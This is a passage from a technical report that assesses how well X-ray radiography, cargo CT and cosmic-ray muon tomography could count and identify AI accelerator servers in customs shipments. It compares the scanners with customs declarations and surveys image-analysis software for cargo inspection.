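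Other cargo in the beam's path makes the estimate of atomic number much worse. In a second simulation, Lalor and Danagoulian placed aluminum behind steel slabs and subtracted the effect of the steel, which they had estimated from the area around the aluminum. The uncertainty in aluminum's atomic number, which is 13, was 8 behind 50 grams of steel per square centimeter and 18 behind 200 grams per square centimeter. The subtraction also requires an area of the image that shows only the steel, and an image of a crowded container may not have one.

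Dual-energy scanning can show that a crate declared as servers contains mostly mid-weight metals rather than, for example, sand or lead. It does little to help find accelerators among other electronics.

### What the pixels can show

Shape is more informative than material, and pixel size limits how much of it a scan can show. At 5 millimeters per pixel, a DGX B300 seen from above would cover about 97 by 181 pixels. An officer could clearly see its outline and, in most packing arrangements, the air gaps between servers. The 4.4-centimeter trays in a GB300 rack would each be about nine pixels high. Based on the earlier areal density estimates, a compute tray would let through about 7 percent of a 5 MeV beam from the side, and a switch tray about 20 percent. That three-to-one contrast across nine pixels should be enough to count the trays.

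Heat sinks are also large enough. Assuming an aluminum heat sink is 10 centimeters tall and 40 percent solid, it would let through about 29 percent less of a beam from above than the gap beside it would. The number of heat sinks an officer could count depends heavily on the beam's direction. In an air-cooled server, a beam from above could show all eight separately. From the side, the two rows of four would overlap, and the officer would see at most four blocks. From the front, the officer would see two. A horizontal fan beam, like the one in Jaccard and colleagues' scanner, would therefore often give a poorer count than the downward beam that Katz chose for other reasons.

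The fins of a heat sink are only a few millimeters apart and would merge into a gray block. The chip under the heat sink is wide enough to cover a dozen pixels in each direction, but it would absorb only about 5 percent of the beam. A powerful scanner can measure a 5 percent difference against an even background. Inside a server, though, the absorption of the fins, screws, cables and power components above and below the chip varies by more than that from one pixel to the next, so the chip would not be distinguishable. Its memory stacks, about a centimeter across, would cover two pixels each.

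An image is therefore unlikely to reveal the chip's model. Lenovo's B200 and H200 servers differ in weight by 2 percent, and that difference, if spread evenly, would change the transmitted beam by less than 3 percent. An officer could recognize the model indirectly if its server had a distinctive layout, but successive generations may share a layout, as the GB200 and GB300 racks do.

A scanner's actual resolution is also worse than its pixel size suggests. Two parts look separate only if the gap between them covers at least a pixel or so, and the size of the X-ray source, stray radiation and vibration all blur the edges. According to iTeh's *Radiation protection instrumentation*, the international standard for these machines therefore includes tests with real objects, such as wire detection and steel penetration. A similar test with a real server would be a better guide than any pixel figure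 to whether a scanner can count accelerators.

### Overlapping cargo, second views and tomography

So far, this section has treated the server as the only object in the beam. In a loaded container, everything along a ray's path contributes to the same pixel, so an officer sees all the layers at once, like stacked transparencies. A server behind a pallet of machine parts would still remove about 73 percent of the rays that reached it. Its outline might still be visible, but the edges of the machine parts would cross those of the heat sinks in the image.

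The size of the cargo adds to the difficulty. Rogers and colleagues compare a 40-foot container, with a volume of 67.6 cubic meters, to a piece of hand luggage of 0.063 cubic meters, which is less than a thousandth of the size. A handgun that fills much of a baggage image is a tiny mark in a cargo image, and a loose accelerator card is not much bigger than a handgun.

Changing the beam's angle can separate objects that overlap in the image. In the simulation of plutonium among iron spheres, a vertical ray through the plutonium would have passed through the centers of two spheres, making the plutonium undetectable. It was visible only because the ray was tilted by 13 degrees and passed through just one sphere. For two packaged DGX B300 servers, one on top of the other, the same tilt would offset their images by about 25 centimeters, so the two grids of heat sinks would still partly overlap.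 Katz also suggests using two crossing beams, which would show how deep an object lies and whether it is compact from both directions.

Two views at right angles would help most with declared servers. The top view could show how many heat sinks are in each stack, and the side view could show how many servers. Shikhaliev notes that in a crowded container of unknown goods, objects may overlap as much in the second image as in the first.

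Computed tomography (CT) separates objects that overlap in an ordinary radiograph. The scanner records the cargo from many angles, and a computer calculates how strongly each point in the cargo absorbs X-rays, producing a series of cross-sectional images, or slices. Shikhaliev simulated a CT machine for large cargo that takes 720 views as its 9 MV source travels 258 degrees around the load. It would produce a slice with 2-millimeter resolution in 60 seconds and could image up to 32 centimeters of steel, compared with about 40 centimeters for an ordinary radiograph.

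One of Shikhaliev's tests closely resembles a counting problem. A steel box held a pile of 19 metal tubes, each 15 centimeters across, about the size of a large heat sink. In the radiograph, the tube walls overlapped and were unrecognizable, but the CT slice showed how the tubes were arranged. The slice was noisy and streaked with all 19 tubes, because so few rays got through the pile, and much clearer with six.

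Unlike dual-energy radiographs, CT also measures the absorption of each small volume, which depends mainly on its density. On Shikhaliev's scale for the 9 MV beam, steel is 0, air is −1,000 and aluminum is about −690, with an uncertainty of 6 to 15. Shikhaliev did not include copper, but it is about 14 percent denser than steel, so its value should be about 140. Solid blocks of copper, steel and aluminum would then be easy to distinguish. Fins thinner than the resolution would blend with the air between them and give a lower value.

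The main drawback of CT is the time it takes. At one minute per 2-millimeter slice, scanning a whole 12-meter container would take 100 hours, so Shikhaliev proposes CT as a second step for places where the radiograph is inconclusive. If a server lay with its 90-centimeter depth along the container, scanning one slice every 5 centimeters would take 18 minutes, and the slices should pass through every heat sink. That might be acceptable for a declared shipment of a few servers.

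MULTISCAN 3D, a European project that ran from 2021 to 2025, tried to make CT fast enough for whole containers. It replaces the rotating machine with a fixed ring of sources and detectors that the cargo moves through. According to *New static 3D X-ray scans improve container inspections at ports*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, the team tested a 5-meter prototype of its detectors near Paris on a real container that held imitation drugs. The first 3D images combined 44 views and had a resolution of 2 to 3 centimeters. The goal is to scan each container in 3 to 4 minutes.

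At the 3D image's resolution of 2 to 3 centimeters, a large heat sink would be a recognizable lump, but a 4.4-centimeter tray would be only about two pixels high, barely enough to separate it from its neighbors. The same system produces flat images with a resolution below 2 millimeters. Inspectors could use the 3D image to locate the servers and the flat image to see detail, although objects would still overlap in the flat image. The test used conventional particle accelerators, not the laser-driven X-ray source that the project envisages, which would collect the data for a slice in a tenth of a second.

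### Scanner classes

Customs X-ray systems typically use energies of 2.5 to 9 MeV, according to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum's *Annex 2 Background Information to the Questionnaire*. Some scanners use gamma rays from radioactive cobalt or cesium instead. Cobalt's gamma rays have energies just over 1 MeV, which Katz considers too low to pick out nuclear material among large amounts of ordinary metal.

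At its land borders, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses low-energy portals for passenger vehicles and multi-energy portals for commercial ones. The Government Accountability Office's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) reports that 52 of 153 planned large-scale systems were fully operational in February 2025. Trucks drive through the multi-energy portals, and one at a checkpoint near Laredo, Texas, scans more than 150 containers an hour, according to CBP (2024). The main X-ray unit in these portals produces images through 30 centimeters of steel, according to RFID Journal's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Launches Multi-Technology Screening Solution*. The stated limit for a competing product, Astrophysics' *HXP-FreightScan Plus™*, is 34 centimeters. These limits are the thickest steel through which a scanner can still detect anything, and fine detail is lost at much smaller thicknesses.

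Scanners for air cargo are often weaker. A British customs ruling, *Information for ruling 600005931* (2023), describes a 2.5 MeV machine for pallets and aircraft containers. The table compares it with larger systems.

| Scanner | Maximum energy | Steel penetration | Speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pallet scanner | 2.5 MeV | — | 0.3 m/s, up to 30 pallets an hour | *Information for ruling 600005931* |
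| Air container scanner with two views | 3 and 6 MeV | — | 0.2 m/s, about 40 seconds for both views | Udod and colleagues |
| US multi-energy truck portal | — | 30 cm | up to 150 vehicles an hour | RFID Journal |
| Commercial truck portal | 4 and 6 MeV | up to 34 cm | up to 160 trucks an hour | Astrophysics |
| Rail scanner | 6 MeV | — | trains at up to 60 km/h | Jaccard and colleagues; Rogers and colleagues |
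| High-power container scanner | 9 MeV | about 40 cm | 0.6 m/s | Shikhaliev |
| Container CT (simulated) | 9 MeV | 32 cm | 60 seconds per slice | Shikhaliev |

A truck portal can handle 150 vehicles an hour. At that rate it has 24 seconds for each, which is ample time to take an image but may not be enough for an officer to study it.

Air-cargo scanners matter most for AI hardware, because most of it ships by air. If the rays from a 2.5 MeV source behave on average like rays of 1 MeV, iron's attenuation coefficient is about 0.06, twice the value at 5 MeV. By a rough calculation, about 8 percent of the rays would then pass through a DGX B300 from side to side, and 2.6 percent through a GB300 rack. Only about 0.15 percent would pass through the rack from front to back. Such a scanner could probably image single servers and one row of racks, but several servers in a line would be difficult to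 image.

Many air cargo scanners use far lower energies. ADS's *Smiths Detection's SDX 100100 DV HC on TSA ACSTL* (2025), a notice from a British industry association, reports that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) added a scanner with two 160 kV sources to its approved cargo equipment list in late 2025. That is in the low-energy range of the earlier table, where about one ray in 4,400 passes through a DGX B300 from side to side. The denser parts of a server would appear black, even with two views. Baggage scanners have similar limits and smaller tunnels. *STING-BEE* (2025), a study of automated baggage inspection, describes one with a tunnel 80 centimeters wide and 65 high and a 200-kilogram load limit. A packaged DGX B300 is too tall and slightly too heavy for it. Boxes of loose cards would fit, and low-energy rays work well for imaging thin electronics.

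CT is also coming into use for air cargo, mainly to find explosives. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* describes a TSA field assessment of a CT system from January 2020 to April 2021. ALERT's *Screening Palletized Cargo for Threat Materials* reports that the company Astrophysics is developing, with US government support, a scanner for a whole pallet 4 feet square and 65 inches high. The most relevant images for accelerators are in a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory presentation, *High-Energy X-Ray Dense Air Cargo Scanner* (Bendahan, 2023), which reproduces CT slices of a laptop inside an aircraft container, with its wires, capacitors and batteries visible. A scanner that can show a laptop's capacitors should also be able to show the layout of a server or an accelerator card, although a laptop absorbs much less of the beam than a server. The older machine that made these images took an hour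 per container. Bendahan's own 3 MV design is meant to handle 20 pallets an hour, but in 2023 it had no funding yet for a prototype.

The Chinese manufacturer Nuctech sells a CT scanner for whole aircraft containers and pallets, with a tunnel 4 meters wide and 3 meters high. The company writes in Uniting Aviation's *How next-generation CT technology is transforming cargo screening* that its images can show individual smartphones in bulk shipments and help check them against the manifest. China's civil aviation authority has certified the machine for detecting explosives, which is a different task from counting electronics. If the company's description is accurate, inspectors should also be able to count boxed accelerator cards, which are larger than smartphones. Telling them from gaming cards of the same size would still depend on differences in internal layout.

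## How muon tomography images a container

Muons pass through cargo that would stop an X-ray beam, and their paths show how deep an object lies, which a single radiograph does not. The drawback is that muons are scarce. An X-ray machine can send millions of rays to each pixel within seconds, while a muon scanner has to wait for muons to arrive from the sky.

### Where muons come from

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, mostly protons. *Cosmic-Ray Tomography for Border Security*, a review by Barnes, Georgadze and colleagues (2023), explains that cosmic rays strike atomic nuclei in the upper atmosphere and produce particles called pions and kaons. These decay into muons 15 to 30 kilometers above sea level. A muon has about 207 times the mass of an electron and, at rest, lasts about two millionths of a second on average. Muons still reach the ground because they travel at nearly the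 speed of light and relativity slows their decay.

According to Katz, about one muon a minute crosses each square centimeter at sea level. The mean muon energy is about 3 billion electronvolts (3 GeV), about 300 times the maximum energy of X-rays from a 10 MeV scanner. Most muons arrive from near the vertical, and the flux is proportional to the square of the cosine of the angle from vertical.

A muon loses about 2 MeV for each gram per square centimeter that it crosses, mainly by knocking electrons out of atoms. At 3 GeV it can therefore pass through about 1,500 grams per square centimeter, or 1.9 meters of solid steel. A DGX B300 server would take less than 3 percent of its energy from top to bottom. A GB300 rack, which stops nearly all X-rays in that direction, would take about 16 percent. (These are calculations from the areal densities estimated earlier.)

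### From tracks to a three-dimensional image

A muon scanner has flat detectors above and below the container. Some designs use drift tubes, which are gas-filled metal tubes with a thin wire along the center. A passing muon frees electrons from the gas, and the electrons drift to the wire. The longer they take, the farther from the wire the muon passed. According to Katz, scanners from Decision Sciences, a company that grew out of research at Los Alamos National Laboratory, use this timing to locate a track to within 0.25 millimeters. Other designs use strips or fibers of scintillator, a plastic that flashes when a muon crosses it.

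Two or more points above the container fix the muon's incoming direction, and two or more below fix its outgoing direction. The angle between the two lines is the muon's total deflection. It comes from a great many small deflections, as the electric charge of one nucleus after another pushes the muon slightly off course. The pushes are random, so muons that cross the same object leave it at different angles, which roughly follow a bell curve centered on zero. Barnes and colleagues give the width of that curve, measured in one plane, as:

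θ₀ = (13.6 MeV / βcp) × √(x/X₀) × [1 + 0.038 ln(x/X₀)]

Here p is the muon's momentum, c is the speed of light and β is the muon's speed as a fraction of c. The thickness of the material is x, and X₀ is its radiation length. The shorter the radiation length, the more strongly a given thickness scatters muons. The angle θ₀ is in radians. A deflection of one milliradian, a thousandth of a radian, moves a muon sideways by 1 millimeter for every meter it travels.

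The radiation length depends steeply on atomic number. With A for the atomic mass, Katz gives it in grams per square centimeter as:

X₀ = 716 A / [Z(Z + 1) ln(287/√Z)]

Dense metals with a high atomic number therefore scatter muons far more than the same thickness of iron does.

To locate a deflection, software extends the muon's incoming line downwards and its outgoing line upwards. If the muon changed direction at one point, the lines should meet there. With real measurements they narrowly miss, so the software uses the midpoint of the shortest segment between them, which physicists call the point of closest approach. It then divides the container into cubes, often about a centimeter wide, and groups the deflection angles by cube. A lump of uranium appears as a cluster of points with large angles.

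Katz points out that the method works better in three dimensions than in two. In two dimensions, any two lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere, even if the muon changed direction at two other places. In three dimensions, the lines of such a muon usually pass each other at a distance, so the software can discard that muon.

However, ordinary cargo deflects a muon slightly all the way through, so no single point marks where the deflection happened. Barnes and colleagues report that, with imperfect detectors, up to 40 percent of the calculated points can lie outside the container. Some alternative methods spread each muon's deflection angle over all the cubes near its incoming and outgoing paths, which gives smoother images. Others repeatedly adjust a model of the cargo until it fits the tracks, which takes much more computing.

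Small deflections are also hard to locate. If one line is off by a distance d, the crossing point moves along the track by about d/θ, where θ is the deflection. An error of 1 millimeter would shift the point by about 3 centimeters for a deflection of 29 milliradians and by about 14 centimeters for a deflection of 7 milliradians. Because most tracks are steep, the blur is mainly vertical, so a weakly scattering object should have a sharper outline from above than from the side.

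### How much a server deflects muons

The table applies the formula to muons of 3 GeV. The radiation lengths of uranium and iron come from Katz. For mixtures, Georgadze's *Rapid cargo verification with cosmic ray muon scattering and absorption tomography* (2024) divides each ingredient's share of the weight by that ingredient's radiation length, adds the results and takes the inverse of the sum. A mixture of equal parts aluminum, steel and copper, with some circuit board added, has a radiation length of about 17 grams per square centimeter. The calculation uses that value for both the server and the chip package.

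| Object | Thickness | Radiation length | Thickness in radiation lengths | Typical deflection (milliradians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | 10 cm | 0.31 cm | 32 | 29 |
| Steel | 4 cm | 1.86 cm | 2.2 | 7 |
| DGX B300 seen from above | 39 g/cm² | 17 g/cm² | 2.3 | 7 |
| Chip package | 1.6 g/cm² | 17 g/cm² | 0.09 | 1.3 |

The server deflects muons about as much as 4 centimeters of steel does, and about a quarter as much as the uranium. Many kinds of machinery would deflect them by the same amount. The package alone deflects muons by an angle close to the measurement error of a good detector, which is about 1 to 3 milliradians.

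Muons vary widely in momentum, and their deflection is inversely proportional to their momentum, so a slow muon in light cargo can turn by the same angle as a fast one in dense cargo. A Canadian detector called CRIPT estimates each muon's momentum from its deflection in 10-centimeter-thick steel slabs below the cargo. Most scanners lack such an instrument and have to average over many muons.

### What one minute can measure

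The mean squared deflection is useful because it is nearly proportional to the amount of material, but the number of muons limits its precision. Each muon provides two deflections, one in each of two perpendicular vertical planes. If all muons had the same momentum, N of them would give the mean squared deflection with a relative uncertainty of about 1/√N. The next table assumes that the detectors record every muon, so real uncertainties would be larger.

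| Area seen from above | Muons per minute | Uncertainty after one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of a 6-meter container | about 140,000 | 0.3% |
| DGX B300 server | 4,400 | 1.5% |
| Heat sink, 10 × 10 cm | 100 | 10% |
| Chip package, 5 × 5 cm | 25 | 20% |

One minute is enough to measure the server as a whole. Replacing it with the same weight of sand over the same area would lower the mean squared deflection by almost 40 percent, and replacing it with the same weight of solid steel would raise it by about 16 percent. Both changes are much larger than the uncertainty, even if the real uncertainty is several times the ideal.

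Counting heat sinks would take longer. Muons that pass through one of the aluminum heat sinks assumed earlier should have a mean squared deflection about 20 percent higher than those that pass through the gap beside it. In the ideal case, detecting a clear difference would take about 450 muons in each place, or five minutes. But a muon traveling 30 degrees from the vertical moves 25 centimeters sideways as it crosses the server, so its deflection can't be attributed to a single heat sink. Only about 6 percent of muons come within 10 degrees of the vertical, and using these alone would take more than an hour. Software that follows slanted tracks through the server could use more of the muons.

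A muon scanner can't practically inspect the chip package. The package makes up only about 4 percent of the material a vertical muon passes through in the server, and detecting a change that small would take at least four hours even with perfect detectors. The scanner also couldn't distinguish deflections in the chip from those in the metal a few centimeters above it. The same vertical blur would merge the thin trays of a GB300 rack in the image.

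### Tests with dense metals

Most of the early evidence comes from the search for nuclear material. Katz describes simulations by Morris and colleagues of a 10-centimeter tungsten cube in a cargo van. One minute of muon exposure was enough to detect the cube, even near the large pieces of iron under the engine block or above the differential. Tungsten is about as dense as uranium and has an atomic number of 74. By the formula above, the cube is about 28 radiation lengths thick, 12 times as many as the server.

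Decision Sciences then built prototypes large enough for vehicles and containers. In a car and a light truck, its detectors found 2 kilograms of uranium inside an 18-kilogram lead cube. In a tractor-trailer, they found 6 kilograms of uranium inside 58 kilograms of lead. Katz notes that the lead made the task easier, since a bare piece of uranium or plutonium would be smaller and deflect muons less. The tractor-trailer scanner had coarser resolution than the smaller one because muons travel farther between its detectors.

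*Noise reduction in muon tomography for detecting high density objects* (2013) describes a prototype that was also tested with real muons, at the Legnaro laboratories of Italy's nuclear physics institute, INFN. It used two large detectors designed for a particle physics experiment. A container of scrap iron sat between them, with a lead block measuring 25 by 25 by 20 centimeters inside. The block was easy to recognize in the image. The scrap made this a harder test than a block in an otherwise empty container, but the lead was still about 36 radiation lengths thick.

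At the University of Catania, Riggi and colleagues built a scanner the size of a shipping container. *The Muon Portal Project* gives its dimensions as 6 by 3 by 7 meters, with 4,800 scintillator strips in four planes. The scanner located a lead block about 20 centimeters across, according to Physics World's *Prototype detector uses cosmic muons to scan shipping containers* (2021). But Barnes and colleagues report that an acceptable image of a lead block took 4 to 8 hours because the scanner captured only about 18 percent of muons completely. The team planned to raise this to 44 percent, which would shorten the scan to perhaps 2 to 3 hours. An earlier design study, *Muon tomography imaging algorithms for nuclear threat detection inside large volume containers* (2013), estimated that the scanner could identify threat objects as small as about 5 centimeters in a reasonable time.

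These results show that muon scanners can find lumps of heavy metal in times ranging from a minute in simulation to hours with real equipment. A server is harder to detect. In a 2026 conference abstract, Zahraa Zaher reported that a neural network improved the identification of materials with a high atomic number but did less well with lighter ones (Wigner Research Centre for Physics, *Book of Abstracts*, 2026).

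### Tests with lighter materials

Experiments on lighter materials are more relevant to electronics. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing measured flour, aluminum, steel and lead with real muons and trained software to tell them apart. Barnes and colleagues report that its overall accuracy was 70 percent after one minute, 95 percent after five and 99 percent after ten. Aluminum was the hardest to classify, with an accuracy of only 50 percent after one minute.

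CosmoPort, an EU-funded project, is developing a muon scanner for customs. *Classifying low-Z materials with muon scattering tomography for border security* (Reed, Kiisk and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory test with 6-centimeter cubes of various light materials. Each scan lasted 30 minutes. A single model that chose among all the materials was right 74 percent of the time, and a set of models that compared them in pairs and then voted reached 98.7 percent.

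About 1,100 muons would cross such a cube in half an hour, and a DGX B300 receives as many in 15 seconds. That suggests a short scan could give some information about the average material of a whole server. The laboratory conditions were favorable, however. Each cube lay 2 centimeters below the upper detectors, the researchers gave the software its position, and the models had been trained on every material tested. Reed and colleagues call the setup simple and unrealistic.

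Mixed and packaged goods are harder to identify. *Transfer learning could help muon tomography identify illicit nuclear materials* (Johnston, 2026) describes a Chinese team that trained software to recognize metals behind a coating of aluminum or polyethylene. The team used only simulated muons, 500,000 for each target. An area the size of a server's footprint would take almost two hours to receive that many.

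### Trials at borders

According to Barnes and colleagues, Decision Sciences says it operates commercial scanners in the Bahamas, in Singapore and at the US border with Mexico. The company also claims that a 4.5-minute scan found 1,900 kilograms of marijuana inside metal rolls after X-rays had failed to penetrate the steel. It also reports identifying a cocaine substitute among pallets of bananas in a 10-minute test. The company selected these successes, so they don't show how often the scanner misses something or raises a false alarm.

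Singapore's government has tested a muon scanner. *The next generation of cargo inspection* (Lim, 2024), an article from the government technology agency HTX, describes the scanner as a second step for cargo that looks suspicious in an X-ray image. HTX says muons can penetrate more than a meter of steel, well beyond the limit of its X-rays. Staff hid narcotics, explosives and radiological material in test shipments. The scanner detected unexpected voids that could be contraband and located the radiological material. Lim gives no scan times, detection rates or false positive rates.

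The largest European effort was SilentBorder, which ran from May 2021 to April 2025 and aimed to scan containers up to 20 feet long, according to *SilentBorder* (2022), a project page from Frontex, the EU's border agency. A CORDIS progress report, *Cosmic Ray Tomograph for Identification of Hazardous and Illegal Goods*, said the scanner would allow significantly faster clearance than standard X-ray systems.

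*Anomaly Detection in Operational Muon Cargo Inspection with Real Scan Data* (Bueno Rodriguez, Sattler and colleagues, June 2026) describes the first operational deployment of a neural network that looks for anomalies in muon scans of maritime containers. The team had few real measurements, so it trained the network largely on simulated ones. The cargo consisted of tanks of liquid with different contents and fill levels, and each simulated scan lasted an hour.

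The slides for the talk *Anomaly Detection in Operational Muon Cargo Inspection* (Bueno Rodriguez, 2026) report a score above 0.75 on real data. The score is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen anomalous example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing would score 0.5. At 0.75, the network gets one comparison in four wrong, which is far from the low false positive rates that screening requires. The result shows that software trained on simulations can work on real scans, but liquids in tanks are much simpler than electronics.

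The scan times reported for real equipment and realistic simulations are far longer than a busy port could allow for every container. Barnes and colleagues give the typical range for cargo as 1 to 30 minutes and suggest muons as a second check on ambiguous X-ray images. In *Muography @DLR*, a presentation from the German Aerospace Center, Barnes, Alameddine and colleagues show a cargo image that took four hours of natural muons. (Resolving single fuel rods in a sealed cask took 75 hours of ideal data.)

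The same presentation includes a second cargo image, made in seconds with an artificial muon beam. *SilentBorder2* (Barnes, 2026) announces a three-year project to develop a compact source of this kind, with a target resolution below a millimeter. If the source cut imaging time from four hours to a few seconds, tens of thousands of muons a minute could cross a chip package. Vertical blur would then matter more than the number of muons. An artificial source would also lack one advantage of natural muons, which is that the scanner adds no radiation of its own.

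### Checking a uniform load against its declaration

A scanner can work much faster if it doesn't have to form an image. In Georgadze's 2024 simulation, the scanner checks whether the whole load affects muons as the declared goods would, by measuring how strongly the cargo deflects muons and how many it stops. A muon that registers above the container but not below has either stopped in the cargo or left through the side. Deflection depends on density and atomic number, while stopping depends mainly on density, so the two measurements distinguish materials better than either alone.

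Georgadze tested whether muons could reveal cigarettes declared as paper towels by simulating 5,000 scans of each load. Each scan used 100,000 muons spread over 100 square meters, and the detectors recorded about 10,000 of them. He equates this with about 10 seconds of scanning. With the best detectors, which located each muon to within about a quarter of a millimeter, the two loads were 5.5 standard deviations apart, so random variation would almost never make one look like the other. With detectors ten times coarser, the separation was 3.6 or 3.9 standard deviations (the paper gives both figures).

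Ten seconds are enough because the cigarettes fill almost the entire container, so all 10,000 muons cross the same material and contribute to one average. A small object inside other cargo would affect only the few muons that crossed it. The simulation also assumes detectors that register every muon, whereas the Catania prototype missed most of them. A scale might also catch this fraud, since at Georgadze's densities the cigarettes would weigh about 5.9 metric tons and the paper towels about 3.7.

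*Rapid Muon Tomography for Border Security* (Georgadze, 2025) simulates a two-stage inspection. The scanner first compares the measured deflection and stopping of muons with the values expected from the customs declaration, which takes 10 to 20 seconds. If the measurements don't match, it collects muons for another 1 to 5 minutes to form an image. In one scenario, branded jeans in loose packaging replaced part of a load of cheap, tightly packed jeans, and the comparison revealed the substitution in 10 seconds. In another, it detected 500 kilograms of explosive among boxes of dry pasta. Georgadze states that the rapid check is particularly effective for uniform loads of a single material or product.

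Finding the hidden boxes in an image is harder. In *Automated object detection for muon tomography data analysis*, Georgadze (2023) simulated scans of 5 to 10 minutes. Explosives were easy to detect among clothes, harder to detect among bananas, and not reliably detected in dry pasta until he divided the image into an upper and a lower layer. The pasta had a density of 0.95 grams per cubic centimeter, close to that of a DGX B300. Picking out a few accelerators among ordinary servers would be even harder, because their materials differ much less than pasta and explosives do.

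Identical servers could count as a uniform load, even though the heat sinks, fans and foam in each crate affect muons differently. The same pattern repeats in every crate, so the average should be predictable. No table of materials lists the expected values, so they would have to come from a scan of a genuine shipment packed in the same way. Judging by their dimensions, 30 packaged DGX B300s would fit into a 6-meter container in two layers, if the crates can be stacked. The shipment would contain 240 accelerators and weigh about 6.2 metric tons, close to the weight of the simulated cigarettes. Under Georgadze's assumptions, checking this container could also take about 10 seconds.

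Air shipments are usually smaller. A single crate covers about a sixteenth of the container's floor area, so it would need nearly three minutes to receive as many muons. A GB300 rack would need about three and a half minutes. A pallet that combined servers with cables, switches and spare parts would have a predictable average only if the declaration listed the quantities and the packers always arranged them the same way.

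With 10,000 muons, the ideal uncertainty is about 1 percent. One missing server out of 30 would lower the total amount of material by about 3 percent, which the scan might just detect and a scale would detect more easily. Muons are most useful for detecting the wrong material in a load of the right weight, such as crates full of sand. Ordinary servers of the same total weight would probably pass because they contain much the same metals.

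## Comparing an image with a declared inventory

An officer or a computer program checks a declaration by comparing the scan with the shipping papers. Researchers have measured how well software can confirm that a container is empty, or that its contents belong to the declared customs category. Counting the units and identifying the exact model are harder. Nobody appears to have published a test of such software on AI accelerators.

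### How an image becomes a verdict

Rogers and colleagues describe the usual customs procedure. Officers select containers based on intelligence or risk analysis, plus a few at random. After the scan, an officer searches the image for threats, anomalies and discrepancies with the manifest. If something looks wrong, staff open the container. Software can mark suspicious areas for the officer. Where scanners are fast enough to image all traffic, it can help choose which containers to inspect.

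A typical program works in four steps:

1. It prepares the image. It crops away the truck, evens out flicker from the X-ray source and removes stray pixels. Some programs also switch to a logarithmic scale, which made car detection substantially more accurate in one set of tests.
2. It looks for shapes or textures that it has learned from earlier images. Real smuggling cases are rare, so researchers often create artificial ones by multiplying the image of an object, pixel by pixel, with a scan of innocent cargo.
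3. It compares what it has recognized with the declared category, weight or number of units.
4. It calculates a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more false declarations but also flags more honest ones.

Indian Customs began developing a system of this kind in 2022. Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar (2026) describe its four models in *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution*. The first proposes customs classifications for the goods it recognizes, and the second checks whether the load is as uniform as the declared goods should be. The third locates individual objects, and the fourth estimates whether the weight fits the density of the declared goods. An officer reviews the image and the models' results, then marks the scan "suspicious" or "not suspicious".

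The system has helped officers find firecrackers declared as miscellaneous items, cosmetics among garments, and cigarettes in a load of air fresheners. Utpat and colleagues report that a larger share of the models' alerts now leads officers to find irregularities, but they give no detection rate or false positive rate. Other designs would read the documents directly. *Non-Intrusive Multimodal AI Framework for Detecting Hazardous Misdeclared Cargo in Maritime Containers* (Chandran, 2026) proposes a program that checks the wording of the shipping papers against the scan, but Chandran has not yet tested it.

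### Checking that a container is empty

Shippers declare about 20 percent of cargo containers as empty, and these are the easiest to check because every empty container of a given type looks much the same. An early program by Orphan and colleagues correctly classified 97.2 percent of images as empty or loaded.

Rogers and colleagues review their later program, which divides the image into small windows, scores the texture of each one and bases its decision on the highest score. On ordinary traffic, it detected 99.3 percent of loaded containers and raised a false alarm on 0.7 percent of empty ones. It also detected 90 percent of small artificial loads, with a false alarm rate of 1 in 197 for loads similar to a liter of water and 1 in 605 for loads similar to 1.5 kilograms of cocaine.

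An accelerator card weighing about 1.15 kilograms is slightly heavier than a liter of water, so software of this kind should detect even a few cards in a supposedly empty container. This is an inference from the cards' weight, not a test result.

The task needs very little image detail. A program by Andrews and colleagues reached 99.2 percent accuracy with images shrunk to 32 by 9 pixels. Each pixel would cover almost 40 centimeters of the length of a 12-meter container.

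### Checking the customs category

Shippers describe the goods in a container with codes from the Harmonized System, an international list of product categories. By 2016, researchers had published only two attempts to check these codes against X-ray images. Tuszynski and colleagues recorded the typical mix of gray levels for each category and assigned each new image to the category it matched most closely. Their accuracy was 48 percent, at a false positive rate of 5 percent. Zhang and colleagues compared textures instead. According to Jaccard and colleagues, Zhang's method put 51 percent of images in the correct category, in a test that left out containers less than half full.

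Neural networks have since done much better, at least on carefully selected images. In *On the application of deep learning methods in the real world*, a master's thesis written with Dutch Customs, Krebbers started from 48,825 scans made in 2014. He trained several networks to sort small patches from them into 14 classes, including bananas, wine, tires, cars, "empty" and "other". The best network correctly identified 99.4 percent of the test patches, averaged across the classes. Krebbers had chosen containers with a single type of goods and checked the selection by hand.

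Results were much worse on unselected cargo. An earlier version of the classifier was more than 90 percent accurate on its own validation images. When Krebbers ran it on the complete dataset, it flagged about 5,200 new examples of the 12 specific classes, but only about 700 were correct. The final network also made mistakes with mixed cargo. In a container of furniture and statues, it classified the statues' heads as watermelons.

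More recent work has similar limits. *Advancing Intelligent Logistics* (2025) tested a network on images from customs ports, supplied by a Malaysian company, with 11 classes including refrigerators, drums, metal scrap and electronic waste. Averaged over ten training runs, the network detected 97.7 percent of the labeled objects, and 98.2 percent of its detections were correct. However, the test set had only 160 images, and mixed cargo was the hardest class. The study found only two publicly accessible datasets of cargo X-rays, so other researchers can rarely repeat such tests.

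*SONAR AI* (Jassim, 2026) describes software that sorts cargo images into 43 categories with a reported accuracy of 94.2 percent. The software recognized 51 of the 58 electronics images (87.9 percent). These figures come from a short summary that does not explain how Jassim collected the images. The software shrinks each image to 256 by 256 pixels. In an image of a 12-meter container, a large heat sink would be only about two pixels long, so a program could recognize electronics at this resolution but could hardly count accelerators.

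Dutch Customs' *Automated X-ray image interpretation* (2023) reports that the agency has trained algorithms on the 300 most common goods in containers, but it gives no error rates. According to the presentation, an algorithm can learn to recognize anything visible in an image if it has enough well-labeled examples.

Research on specific objects suggests that size also affects detection. Jaccard, Rogers and colleagues (2017) detected every image that contained a car, even when other goods hid it, with a false positive rate of 1 in 454. A similar method detected 90 percent of small metal objects such as drills, with a false positive rate of 0.8 percent. A full rack of accelerators is closer to a car in size and regularity, while a loose card is closer to the small metal objects.

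### Why customs categories are too coarse

Software that recognized every customs category perfectly would still not confirm a shipment of accelerators, because the categories combine them with ordinary electronics. Recent US decisions give several examples:

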